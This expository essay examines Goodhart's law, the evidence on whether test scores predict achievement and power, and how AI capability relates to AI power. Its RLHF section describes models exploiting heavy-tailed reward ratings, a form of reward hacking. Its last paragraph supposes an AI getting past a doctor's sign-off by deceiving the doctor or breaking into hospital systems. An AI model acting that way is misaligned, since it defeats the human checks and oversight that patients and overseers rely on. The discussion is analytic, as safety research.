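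*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four cases by what happens as the pass mark rises towards its maximum. In the table, "light" means not heavy-tailed, and the first three examples assume that goal and discrepancy are independent.

| Case | What happens at very high pass marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The score stays correlated with the goal, and the average goal rises to its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed discrepancy |
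| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the average goal still rises to its maximum | Goal and discrepancy both normal |
| Weak | The average goal stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed discrepancy |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum | Large discrepancies go with a low goal |

When both tails are heavy, the result depends on which is heavier. Papers also define the labels differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a case strong if the correlation among top scorers turns negative, even if the goal's average value only falls back to the population average. Under the table's definitions, that case is weak.

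Negative correlations of this kind arise with power-law discrepancies, whose tails shrink like a power of 1/*x*. Suppose the density of the discrepancy falls as 1/*x*⁴ and the pass mark is 10. Candidates with a goal of 1 need a discrepancy of at least 9 to pass, and those who pass have an average discrepancy of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5. Candidates with a goal of 0 need a discrepancy of at least 10, and those who pass have an average score of 15. Fewer of the worse candidates pass, but those who do score higher on average. With an exponential discrepancy, both groups would exceed the pass mark by the same amount on average, and scores among those who passed would be unrelated to the goal.

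### Falling correlations without harm

Selection can keep working even when the correlation between score and goal drops among top scorers. The figures below illustrate this in the normal case, for a test that correlates 0.9 with the goal in the whole population.

| Group selected | Correlation within the group | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.65 | +1.6 |
| Top 1% | 0.54 | +2.4 |
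| Top one in a million | 0.37 | +4.5 |

The correlation falls because members of a highly selected group all have similar scores, while the part of the goal that the score misses varies as much as before. The score no longer separates the group's members well, but choosing them by score was still a good idea. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the average goal keeps rising even when normally distributed discrepancies are correlated with the goal, provided the goal varies more than the discrepancy does.

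Selection can even produce a negative correlation between two things that both help, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox. One of Lewis's readers gives the example of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Students who do well in mathematics tend to do well on the verbal part too, but the correlation can be negative within a single university, because students with similar totals tend to attend the same one. If two students have the same total, the one with the higher mathematics score must have the lower verbal score. An observer who met only students from one such university might conclude that mathematical ability harms verbal ability.

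To find out whether selection does harm, we have to check whether the average value of the goal among those who pass falls as the pass mark rises. We can't determine this from the correlation between the score and the goal alone.

### How selective is too selective?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection can be counterproductive when the selected fraction, *α*, is smaller than *ε*, the ratio of the discrepancy's standard deviation to the goal's. When the discrepancy and the goal are independent, *ε* = √(1/*ρ²* − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation between the measure and the goal. The smallest safe selection would then be about the top 49% with a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% with a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

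These limits, which would rule out most uses of tests, assume a goal with a fixed maximum and a discrepancy that follows a power law. Even in that case they are too strict, because the rule leaves out a constant. A goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.29, and when the discrepancy is small, the average goal of those selected peaks at a selected fraction of about 0.29*ε*. The limits are then roughly the top 14% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 4% at 0.99, or slightly smaller fractions when the tail is very heavy. Stricter selection lowers the average goal, but never below the population average, as long as the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

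With other distributions, the limits are much looser. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the goal also follows a power law, though with a lighter tail than the discrepancy, and *ε* is 1/256. Harm begins only when the selected fraction falls to about one in four million. When discrepancies are normal, selection never becomes harmful, though their rule of thumb suggests that a test with a correlation of 0.99 stops being informative about the people who pass once it selects only about one in 50 billion. So depending on the distributions, a test with a correlation of 0.99 could have a safe limit of one person in 25 or no limit at all.

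### Independence

All these limits assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post finds this implausible, because proxies usually fail in new kinds of cases. Smiles on human-looking faces are normally a sign of happy people, but they wouldn't be in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people. Thomas and Kwa also doubt the assumption. They expect more ambitious plans to vary more in their effects and to be harder to judge, so large values of the goal and large discrepancies would tend to occur together.

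Kwa and colleagues show that the reassuring result breaks easily. Suppose a test measures very weak and very able candidates perfectly, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 for everyone within 1 standard deviation of average ability. The noise averages zero at every level of ability and has a light tail. With a pass mark of +1, those who pass have an average ability of about +0.74. With a pass mark of +3, the average drops to about +0.34, because most of those who pass are middling candidates who got lucky. At very high pass marks, the average rises back towards +1, rather than tending to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say. But it never exceeds +1, so they are still right that no pass mark, however high, picks out the very able.

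When the error depends on the goal, lighter tails can be worse than heavier ones, the reverse of the usual advice. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to zero, its minimum. With lighter tails, large errors are rarer, so an error of a given size occurs only when the goal is even closer to zero. When the pass mark is ten times the smallest possible error, the average goal is roughly 1/100 with one of their heavier tails and 1/10,000 with a lighter one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average goal falls without limit because the errors have heavier tails where the goal is worse, even though the error averages zero and varies equally at every level of the goal.

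El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape users' tastes. They drew 100,000 versions of the system. Estimated and true user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest estimate, 61,099, had a true value of only 986. The best version had a true value of 56,539. They do not treat this toy model as evidence about real systems, but it clearly shows that choosing the option with the highest estimate can give a terrible result even when the overall correlation is good.

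Dependence between goal and error isn't always harmful, and high values sometimes go together. *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* (2026), a reply to Lewis, gives the example of people who reach the top of several fields. Such people should hardly exist if the fields were only weakly related, but they do exist because success in one field can make success in the next more likely. The reply concludes that one has to study the causes in each case, and its author does not know which pattern AI training follows.

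### Uneven noise and the choice of scale

Even when errors are independent of the goal, a higher score can be a worse sign if some measurements are noisier than others and nobody knows which. Neyman considers trials whose noise varies in this way. A moderately good result suggests a good treatment, but an extremely good one suggests an unreliable trial. In his example, expected quality peaks at 0.57 when the result is about 2.8, then falls as the result rises further. Cunningham (2024), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, traces the idea to a 1961 paper by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who showed that someone reasoning by probability will discount extreme observations if the noise has a heavy tail.

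Any score can be written as the goal plus a discrepancy, because the discrepancy can be defined as the difference between them. But the tails depend on the choice of scale. Replacing every score by its logarithm leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same people pass, yet it can turn a heavy-tailed discrepancy into a light-tailed one. The theorems apply only on a scale where their assumptions hold, and there may be no such scale.

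Publishers fit IQ scores to a bell curve, so the scores' light tail is no evidence that their errors have a light tail. Percentages on AI benchmarks have a similar problem because they cannot exceed 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that when a measure has no long upper tail, it can greatly exceed the goal only if the goal's value is unusually low. How often the score badly overstates the goal then depends mainly on how often the goal's value is very low.

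### Selection as a model of training

The theorems so far describe selection, and Thomas and Kwa warn that training is a different process. Kwa and colleagues therefore also studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a language model to produce outputs that are rated highly by a reward model, which is itself trained on people's choices. They usually also penalise the language model for departing from its earlier behaviour, most often using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

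Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail to prevent extreme results when ratings have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that the original model gets a rating above *t* is 1/*t*³. A new version behaves as before in 999 cases out of 1,000, and in the remaining case it gives an answer rated above 10,000. Its average rating rises by about 10 points or more, while the penalty is only about 0.02. If it instead gives an answer rated above a million once in 100,000 cases, the gain is as large and the penalty falls to about 0.0003. A model can thus get an excellent average rating while almost all its answers are no better than before. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent, relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove only that the bad solutions exist, and they think actual training may well find other solutions.

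Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the ratings from two reward models have heavy or light tails. They examined ratings of 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and also searched directly for texts with very high ratings. One test on random text was ambiguous, but the rest of the evidence pointed to light tails. Light tails should make it safer to push ratings higher, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had reported that pushing a reward model's ratings too high made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality, and that whatever earns an undeserved rating also tends to make the answer worse.

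In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and finds whatever plan maximises a proxy based on outcomes, rather than selection from a fixed group. They compare a robot that acts at random, which probably falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent robot that may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than the random one unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results. Their argument concerns an agent that is already powerful and pursues the proxy itself, so it does not apply directly to a developer who picks the model with the best test score. But it shows that the limits for selection from a fixed group can be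 too generous for an agent that can invent new ways to score.

### What one would need to know about real scores

The correlation in an ordinary sample is not enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose a test correlates 0.9 with ability, but one candidate in 10,000 has seen the answers and scores +8. Those candidates have average ability. The correlation falls only to 0.897, and the average ability of the top 1% stays at about +2.4. But the top one in 10,000 now consists entirely of people who have seen the answers, and their average ability is 0. No power law is involved, and the largest possible error is quite modest. The result depends on whether errors large enough to produce a top score are more common than the ability to earn one.

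Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know this in advance for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal precisely. They conclude that the strong case is a plausible default and that developers need to limit how hard they optimise. They are right that developers cannot assume light-tailed errors, but not knowing the tail is no reason to think it is heavy. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors. The argument is stronger if it relies on dependence, since an AI system trained on many tasks has many ways to raise its score that also make its work worse.

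Even without a formula for the goal, a tester can estimate how far a test can be pushed. The tester ranks candidates on one test, then gives the high scorers a second test of the same ability whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. If their average on the second test keeps rising as the pass mark on the first goes up, selection still works in that range. If it levels off or falls, the first test has reached its limit. If the tests share a flaw, such as leaked questions, both will be wrong in the same way. The method also needs many candidates, because finding 100 in the top one in 10,000 means testing about a million.

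## Do the people with the highest test scores achieve the most?

Psychologists can test teenagers and then compare their degrees, earnings and patents thirty years later to see whether the highest scorers achieved more, although each of these measures is only a rough proxy for impact. Many people believe that higher scores stop mattering beyond some point. In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell put that point at an IQ of about 120, which roughly one person in 11 reaches. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, a study of financial well-being, offers a possible reason: people may need a certain minimum of ability to understand complex financial information, and above that minimum other traits may matter more. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk, goes further and argues that IQ tests predict little except at the bottom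 of the scale.

### Looking for a threshold

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) found no score beyond which more ability stopped helping, and no sign that very high ability does harm. They used four long-running studies with 48,558 participants in the United States and Britain. Everyone took an ability test when young, and researchers later recorded how they fared in education, work, health and social life. Brown and colleagues fitted a straight line to each outcome and checked whether a curve fitted better. Ability explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation, depending on the kind of outcome, or correlations of about 0.04 to 0.5. Allowing for a curve explained another 0.1% on average.

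This is better evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 100 than against one at 130, because few people score above 130. Suppose an outcome rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability up to some IQ, then stops rising. If it stops at 100, the best curve explains about 0.8% more of the variation than the best straight line. If it stops at 120, the curve explains about 0.2% more. At 130 it explains only 0.05% more, which is half the average difference that Brown and colleagues found and dismissed as practically insignificant.

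Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side*, tested Taleb's claim by splitting their own participants into three groups by IQ. Income correlated −0.04 with IQ among people below 92, 0.005 in the middle group, and 0.08 among people above 108. This pattern is the opposite of what Taleb predicts, though all three correlations are tiny. Only one outcome clearly fitted his claim: people's ratings of themselves as employees, which correlated 0.46 with IQ in the lowest group and about 0.05 in the other two. Careless answers might explain this, since someone who answers at random gets both a low IQ score and a mediocre self-rating.

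Erceg and colleagues also cite 2013 research on creativity. In laboratory tasks used as a proxy for real-life creative achievement, the originality of people's ideas stopped rising with IQ at about 100, and the number of ideas at about 85. Creative achievement itself showed no such limit.

To learn what happens above 130, researchers need a sample of only very high scorers. The psychologist Julian Stanley began collecting one at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski later took over his Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. Its members took the SAT, a university entrance test, at about 12 or 13, several years early. They all got nearly everything right on tests designed for their age, so those tests could not separate them, but their SAT scores covered most of the scale.

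Within the top 1%, higher scores still went with greater achievement. About 20 years after the test, about 7.5% of those in the top quarter of this group held a patent, compared with about 3.8% of those in the bottom quarter. Those in the top quarter were also about eight times as likely to have a tenure-track post at one of the 50 leading American universities (3.2% against 0.4%). Everyone in the group had been told as a child that they were gifted, so the label alone can't explain these differences.

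Lubinski and Benbow also followed 320 people who had scored in about the top 1 in 10,000 as children. By the age of 38, 44% of them had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of Americans and roughly a quarter to a third of the study's members from the top 1%. Doctorates are the weakest part of this evidence, since people earn them largely by doing well at more academic work. Many members also joined through talent searches, so they probably had unusually ambitious families, and a high score often led to faster or harder courses. Patents measure impact more directly, but more than 90% of even the top quarter had none. The results are strong evidence against a threshold at 120 or 130, but they don't show that a very high score makes great achievement likely.

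A threshold can also be a minimum. *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* discusses the possibility that students below a certain level of ability do badly in very hard courses, even if their other grades are good. Averages over many courses would hide such a minimum. If some kinds of work have a high minimum, very high ability matters more in that work than a straight line fitted to the whole population suggests.

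### How clever are the highest earners?

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, measured people's ability at each level of pay, rather than how they fared at each level of ability, as Brown and colleagues had. They compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men over 11 years around the age of 40 with their scores on the military service tests that nearly all young men in Sweden used to take. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2–3%, according to Linköping University (2023). Ability showed a similar but weaker plateau as occupational prestige rose.

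*Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023), a Wash Park Prophet blog post that quotes the study's description of its sample, points out that the top 1% is only about 590 men. That is still enough to estimate their average to within about one percentile, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a steep rise.

Within weeks, the economist Marko Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish data and found no plateau. His short note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), which he labelled very preliminary, used test results for 476,000 of the 591,000 Finnish-born men born between 1962 and 1979. The main analysis covers those born by 1974, whose earnings he could follow from age 35 to 45, as in the Swedish study. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile of the test. Men at the 90th percentile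 were at the 68th, and the top 1% were at the 80th. Average test scores therefore rose faster with earnings in the range where the Swedish scores levelled off.

Two features of his method could have distorted this result. He weighted the three parts of the test to predict earnings as well as possible, which might have built some of the relation into the score. But the relation had almost the same shape on the army's own nine-point scale. The Finnish register also replaces each wage in the top 1% with a single typical value. This affected almost 90% of the highest earners' yearly wages, and if anything it should have hidden a rise at the top.

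Terviö also compared average earnings across levels of ability. Earnings rose in a nearly straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of the test, and slightly faster above that. He cites related research on Finnish inventors, which found that about 7% of men with the top score in visual puzzles had filed patents, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg published a fuller study in 2024, with over 350,000 men from each of Finland and Norway. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the results were very similar in the two countries. Earnings rose most steeply with test scores among the highest scorers, and scores rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any men with the lowest scores were among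 the top earners.

| Study | People | Quantity averaged | Pattern near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 48,558 Americans and Britons | Outcomes at each ability | Close to a straight line |
| Lubinski and Benbow | Children in the top 1% and top 0.01% | Outcomes at each ability | Still rising |
| Keuschnigg and colleagues | 59,000 Swedish men | Ability at each wage | Flat, with a slight dip |
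| Terviö | 336,000 to 476,000 Finnish men | Both | Steeper |
| Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö | Over 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway | Both | Steeper |

The countries differ less than the argument about plateaus implies. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% of earners scored about 1 standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, so a typical top earner there also has an IQ near 115. In the simplest straight-line model, this gap implies a correlation of about 0.37 between ability and earnings, and a man with an IQ of 145 would be expected to reach about the 87th percentile of earnings.

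Even with the Swedish plateau, pay could keep rising with ability. Suppose each standard deviation of ability raises pay by 20%, and a lottery then multiplies the pay of one man in 100 by ten. Average pay still rises by 20% with each standard deviation, at every level of ability, but the top 1% of earners are the lottery winners, whose ability is only average. A plateau like Sweden's suggests that something other than ability decides who gets the very highest wages. Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected a plateau because sociological theories hold that what matters most at the top is family background and early success that leads to more success.

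Nobody has fully explained why the Swedish results differ. Terviö suggests that some future top earners in Sweden may not have tried hard on the test, or that the two countries may separate earnings from capital income differently. The samples also differ, because the Swedish one includes only men who joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003. That apparently leaves out, for example, a man born in 1965 who started work at 20.

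The richest people get much of their income from capital they own. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, studied Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975. Each standard deviation of ability was associated with about 22% more labour income and, among men who had any capital income, about 80% more of it. Controlling for inheritance made no difference, and when they compared brothers, the effect on capital income was still more than twice the effect on labour income. Studies of wages alone therefore miss the income that depends most on ability, which is also the income that brings control over companies.

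Pay can also rise when ability doesn't. Böhm finds in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* that Swedish finance workers' pay pulled far ahead of other workers' over several decades, while their measured talent did not improve on average or at the top. Earnings partly reflect bargaining power and choice of industry, so they are a poor measure of how much someone has changed the world.

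### Predicting performance at work

Job performance is a more direct measure of what people do. The standard figure for decades came from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. The raw correlation was only about 0.28, but they corrected it for two problems. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which weakens any correlation with them. Firms also rate only the people they hired, and correlations are weaker within a selected group, which psychologists call range restriction.

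Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that reviewers had corrected far too much for range restriction, and admit that they had made the same mistake. If a firm uses the test to hire the top-scoring half of its applicants, the spread of scores among its staff is 60% of the spread among applicants. But in many of the studies, researchers tested existing employees whom the firm had chosen in another way, such as by interview. These methods correlate at most about 0.5 with ability tests, so hiring on one of them leaves at least 90% of the spread in test scores, unless the firm takes fewer than one applicant in ten.

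An observed correlation of 0.30 is corrected to 0.46 if the scores of the people hired are 60% as spread out as the applicants', but only to 0.33 if they are 90% as spread out. Reviewers had based the correction on the few studies that recorded the applicants' scores, nearly all of them studies of the first kind, and applied it to every study. Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.31 for ability tests, and structured interviews replaced ability tests at the top of the ranking. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found an even lower correlation, 0.22, in data from this century.

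Workers who score in the top 1% would perform about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, on average, if the correlation between test scores and job performance were 0.51. That average would be about 0.8 if the correlation were 0.31, and 0.6 if it were 0.22.

Critics reply that missing records don't justify assuming there was little restriction. They add that tests predict performance better in complex jobs, so the figure depends on which jobs a review includes. They have a point about complexity, but Sackett and colleagues have the better argument about the correction. Their argument follows from the arithmetic of selection, unless employers had already chosen most of the workers with a very similar test.

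The critics also dispute what counts as performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports that ability correlates 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which workers carry out parts of their job while an examiner scores them, but only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. The critics consider hands-on tests the better measure, while Sackett objects that they capture what people can do at their best, not what they usually do. Both figures may be right. Ability tests seem to predict what people can do at work quite well, but they are worse at predicting what a supervisor sees over a year, which also depends on effort, health and colleagues. But supervisors also misjudge people, and the correction for unreliable ratings doesn't remove a bias they share.

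### Why school grades can predict more than IQ

Effort may also explain why a less pure measure of intelligence can predict more. *What grades and achievement tests measure* (Borghans, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2016) compared IQ, school grades, personality and achievement tests, which cover knowledge and skills people have learned, in four groups from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. IQ had correlations of 0.38 to 0.70 with achievement tests, but only 0.11 to 0.46 with grades.

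In the British group, IQ explained only about 1% of the variation in wages. Personality explained more, and achievement tests explained more than either. IQ lost about 60% of its ability to predict wages when Borghans and colleagues controlled for achievement scores, and it added almost nothing when they controlled for grades. They think grades and achievement tests predict better because they also reflect personality. A student gets good grades partly by turning up, working steadily and finishing things, and employers pay for the same habits.

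But the IQ scores in the British group came from a single pattern-completion test at age 10, while the grades came from 14 school subjects at 16. A longer IQ test at 16 would probably have done better. In one of the two American groups, IQ predicted wages better than personality did, although that group's survey measured only two personality traits.

Zisman and Ganzach (2022), in *The claim that personality is more important than intelligence*, repeated part of the analysis with six datasets and got the opposite ranking for personality and intelligence. On average, intelligence explained 23% of the variation in educational attainment, while personality explained 5%. For pay, the figures were 8% and 4%. Golsteyn, Heckman and Humphries replied that this replication focused on one finding and ignored their main message. Stankov (2023), in *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life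 Outcomes*, attributes at least some of the disagreement to the tests each side used.

Researchers often treat achievement tests as IQ tests. Borghans and colleagues list 50 papers that measure intelligence with the US military's entrance test, which largely covers school knowledge. Some of the evidence that "IQ" predicts success may therefore partly reflect diligence. The part of a grade that is unrelated to *g* is error when measuring intelligence, but it helps employers predict who will do well.

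### Training people for the test

All of these studies used tests that most people had not prepared for. Scores rise easily with preparation. A 2007 review by John Hausknecht and colleagues found that people who take an ability test a second time gain about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4 IQ points. Coaching between the two attempts makes the gain larger.

If practice improved *g*, scores should rise most on the tests that reflect *g* most strongly. In 2007, Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues pooled 64 studies of retesting and found that scores tended to rise least on those tests. This fits the idea that practice raises the specific part of each result and leaves the common part alone. It isn't proof, since large specific gains could mask a small improvement in *g*. But Filip Lievens and colleagues found further evidence among applicants who took a medical school admission test twice,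 whose second scores reflected *g* less than their first.

Brain training has the same problem. In 2008 a team led by Susanne Jaeggi reported that practising a demanding memory game improved people's scores on a reasoning test. The result drew wide attention because the participants had not practised reasoning puzzles. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed many such experiments. They found that training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but found no convincing evidence that it improved intelligence, schoolwork or reading.

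There is stronger evidence that education raises IQ. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people, using changes in school-leaving laws and similar natural experiments. They estimated that each extra year of school raises IQ by 1 to 5 points, and the gain appeared to last into old age. Schooling also teaches things that are useful outside the test, so capability can rise along with the score. It is less clear that *g* rises. In an earlier study of Scots tested at 11 and again at 70, Ritchie and colleagues found that a model in which education improved particular skills fitted the data better than one in which it improved *g*.

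The benefits of the Perry preschool programme outlasted its effect on IQ. In the 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan randomly assigned 123 poor Black children to the programme or a comparison group. The children in the programme soon led by more than 10 IQ points, but the lead had disappeared by about age 10. Even so, at 40 they earned more and had fewer arrests than the comparison group. James Heckman, one of Borghans's co-authors, attributes this mainly to lasting changes in behaviour and motivation. The sample is small, but an evaluator who looked only at IQ at age 10 would have called the programme a failure.

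### The Flynn effect

The largest known rise in test scores came without any deliberate coaching. Over much of the twentieth century, average IQ in rich countries rose by about 3 points a decade. This is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries in the 1980s. IQ scores don't show the rise because test publishers set the average back to 100 whenever they test a new norm group. The rise is visible in scores from the Finnish army, which did not routinely reset its nine-point scale. The average was 5.05 for men born in 1962, and Terviö reports that it had risen to 5.87 by the mid-1990s, a gain of about 6 IQ points. The army then apparently moved the boundaries between the nine levels, and the average fell to 5.17 in a single year while the underlying results kept improving.

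Taken literally, a steady gain of 3 points a decade means the average person of a century ago would score about 70 today, close to the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Flynn thought this absurd, since people then ran farms and factories and understood the rules of baseball. He argued that modern schooling and work had taught people to classify things and reason about abstract patterns, which raises test scores. The gains were largest on pattern puzzles and small on vocabulary and arithmetic. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues analysed five sets of data in 2004 and concluded that a rise in the underlying abilities could not explain the gains, because some tests had become easier relative to others for people of the same ability.

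Hermo, Paallysaho and colleagues (2022) studied men born between 1962 and 1975, whose logical reasoning scores rose by 4.4 percentile points. In their model, families and schools invest in children's skills, so children develop more of the skills that pay relatively well. On this view, some of the rise reflects a useful skill, although a narrower one than general intelligence. The extra pay associated with each additional percentile point of reasoning fell over the same period.

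No study has cleanly measured how the Flynn effect changed people's lives, because nutrition, schooling and technology improved at the same time. In *Secular rise in economically valuable personality traits*, Jokela, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2017) found that personality traits linked to higher earnings had also risen from one generation of Finnish men to the next, so even a matching rise in earnings would not show whether test scores or personality caused it. The Finnish records show that a test can still rank people usefully while the average score changes, because men with higher scores went on to earn more than others born in the same year. But a man born in 1974 who scored 6 points higher than a man born in 1962 may have grown up when scores were generally higher.

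## Is power mainly a matter of intelligence?

A patent or a high salary gives a person little control over anyone else, so evidence about power has to come from the people who run governments and large companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks such people show how little power depends on the kind of intelligence that tests measure. He published the argument in May 2026, after someone pointed out that his definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, automatically made powerful people intelligent.

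To avoid this circularity, he considers intelligence in a narrower sense, as skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes in the mind. The most powerful people don't have the most of this skill, since physicists have more of it and don't run the world. He suggests that extreme power might correlate even less with this skill than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give us the wrong idea because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, people become powerful mainly by having the authority and trust to make many others work with them. His example is Donald Trump, who is powerful because he gets authority from the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

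Patel applies this to AI. Developers are making their systems smarter by training them on jobs that customers pay for, such as coding, and he thinks skill at these jobs isn't closely tied to power. He accepts that an AI could seek power and that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But coding may not fit his argument, because banks, ministries and power stations all run on software, so an excellent programmer can reach things that an excellent physicist can't.

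His observation about physicists is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if intelligence mattered a great deal, the most powerful people would rarely be the most intelligent, just as the one-in-a-million achievers in the earlier example had an average IQ of only about 121. A reader of Patel's essay made the point by asking whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with 10 extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader argued that power also takes charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk, but that this doesn't make intelligence a weak input.

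### The scores of politicians and executives

Sweden's military tests provide unusually good data on this question. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the test results to election records. Average cognitive scores rose at every step, from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Over six elections, mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the male population mean and members of parliament 0.84, or IQs of about 110 and 113. The table compares politicians with other professions in 2011, when the politicians' averages were slightly lower than these. Both scores in the table run from 1 to 9, and the averages for all men were 5.1 and 5.3.

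| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

An average IQ of 113 among members of parliament implies that a man's chance of entering parliament rises steeply with his score. If members' scores follow a bell curve as wide as the population's, each extra 15 IQ points multiplies that chance by about 2.3. A man with an IQ of 130 is then five times as likely to enter parliament as a man with an IQ of 100, and nearly 30 times as likely as a man with an IQ of 70. Family background explains only part of this, since councillors' lead over their own brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the population.

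The leadership score comes from an interview with a psychologist, who rated each man's maturity, energy and emotional stability. The psychologist had already seen the man's cognitive result, so the two scores are not entirely independent. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that academics are clever but lack leadership, so they don't end up leading organisations. This explanation fits the economists in the table but not the doctors. The doctors outscore mayors on both measures and nearly match members of parliament in leadership, but presumably most of them never wanted to be mayors.

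Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2017), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, used the same tests to study 26,000 Swedish chief executives. The median head of a large company, one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets, scored higher than 92% of men on the psychologists' rating of personality and 83% on the cognitive test, and was taller than 74%. So Patel's guess about height is wrong for this group. Across companies of all sizes, the personality rating mattered most in predicting who became a chief executive, and cognitive ability was more than twice as important as height.

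These results also support part of Patel's case. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median head of a large company. Those in lower management outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than 100 to one. Among chief executives, the three traits together explained only about 7% of the variation in company size and 9% of the variation in pay, and almost none of the differences in how they ran their companies. Founders, who had created their positions instead of being promoted, scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower on the traits than the heads of non-family companies.

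Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Helpful" would be a safer word than "necessary", since plenty of chief executives had ordinary scores. But the results contradict the idea that intelligence stops mattering among the powerful. Of the three traits, cognitive ability best predicted chief executives' pay, and a straight line still fitted well when the researchers divided the top 4% of scorers into four smaller groups.

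None of this evidence covers the extreme power that Patel has in mind. The Swedish records cover men in a stable democracy where parties choose most of the winners by ranking candidates on a list. Nobody has comparable scores for presidents and dictators.

### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) consider "intelligence" and "superintelligence" too slippery to reason with, and center their account of AI on the distinction between capability and power instead. By power they mean a system's ability to change its environment. Making a system more capable doesn't automatically make it more powerful. In an interview quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan describes power as a property of an AI system and its environment together, and adds that people control the environment.

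Suppose a hospital lets an AI suggest prescriptions but requires a doctor to sign them. A much better model would suggest better drugs but still couldn't prescribe them without a doctor's signature. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on AI are like this, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

The obvious weakness is that people can remove the limits themselves. If the suggestions are nearly always right, the hospital will be tempted to save money by dropping the signature. In the Substack post *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to speed up such changes. Capability and power would still be different things, but capable AI would keep gaining power because people found it convenient to give it. A very capable AI might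 also get around the limits by deceiving the doctor or breaking into the hospital's computers. Whether it succeeded would depend on its capability and the hospital's security.

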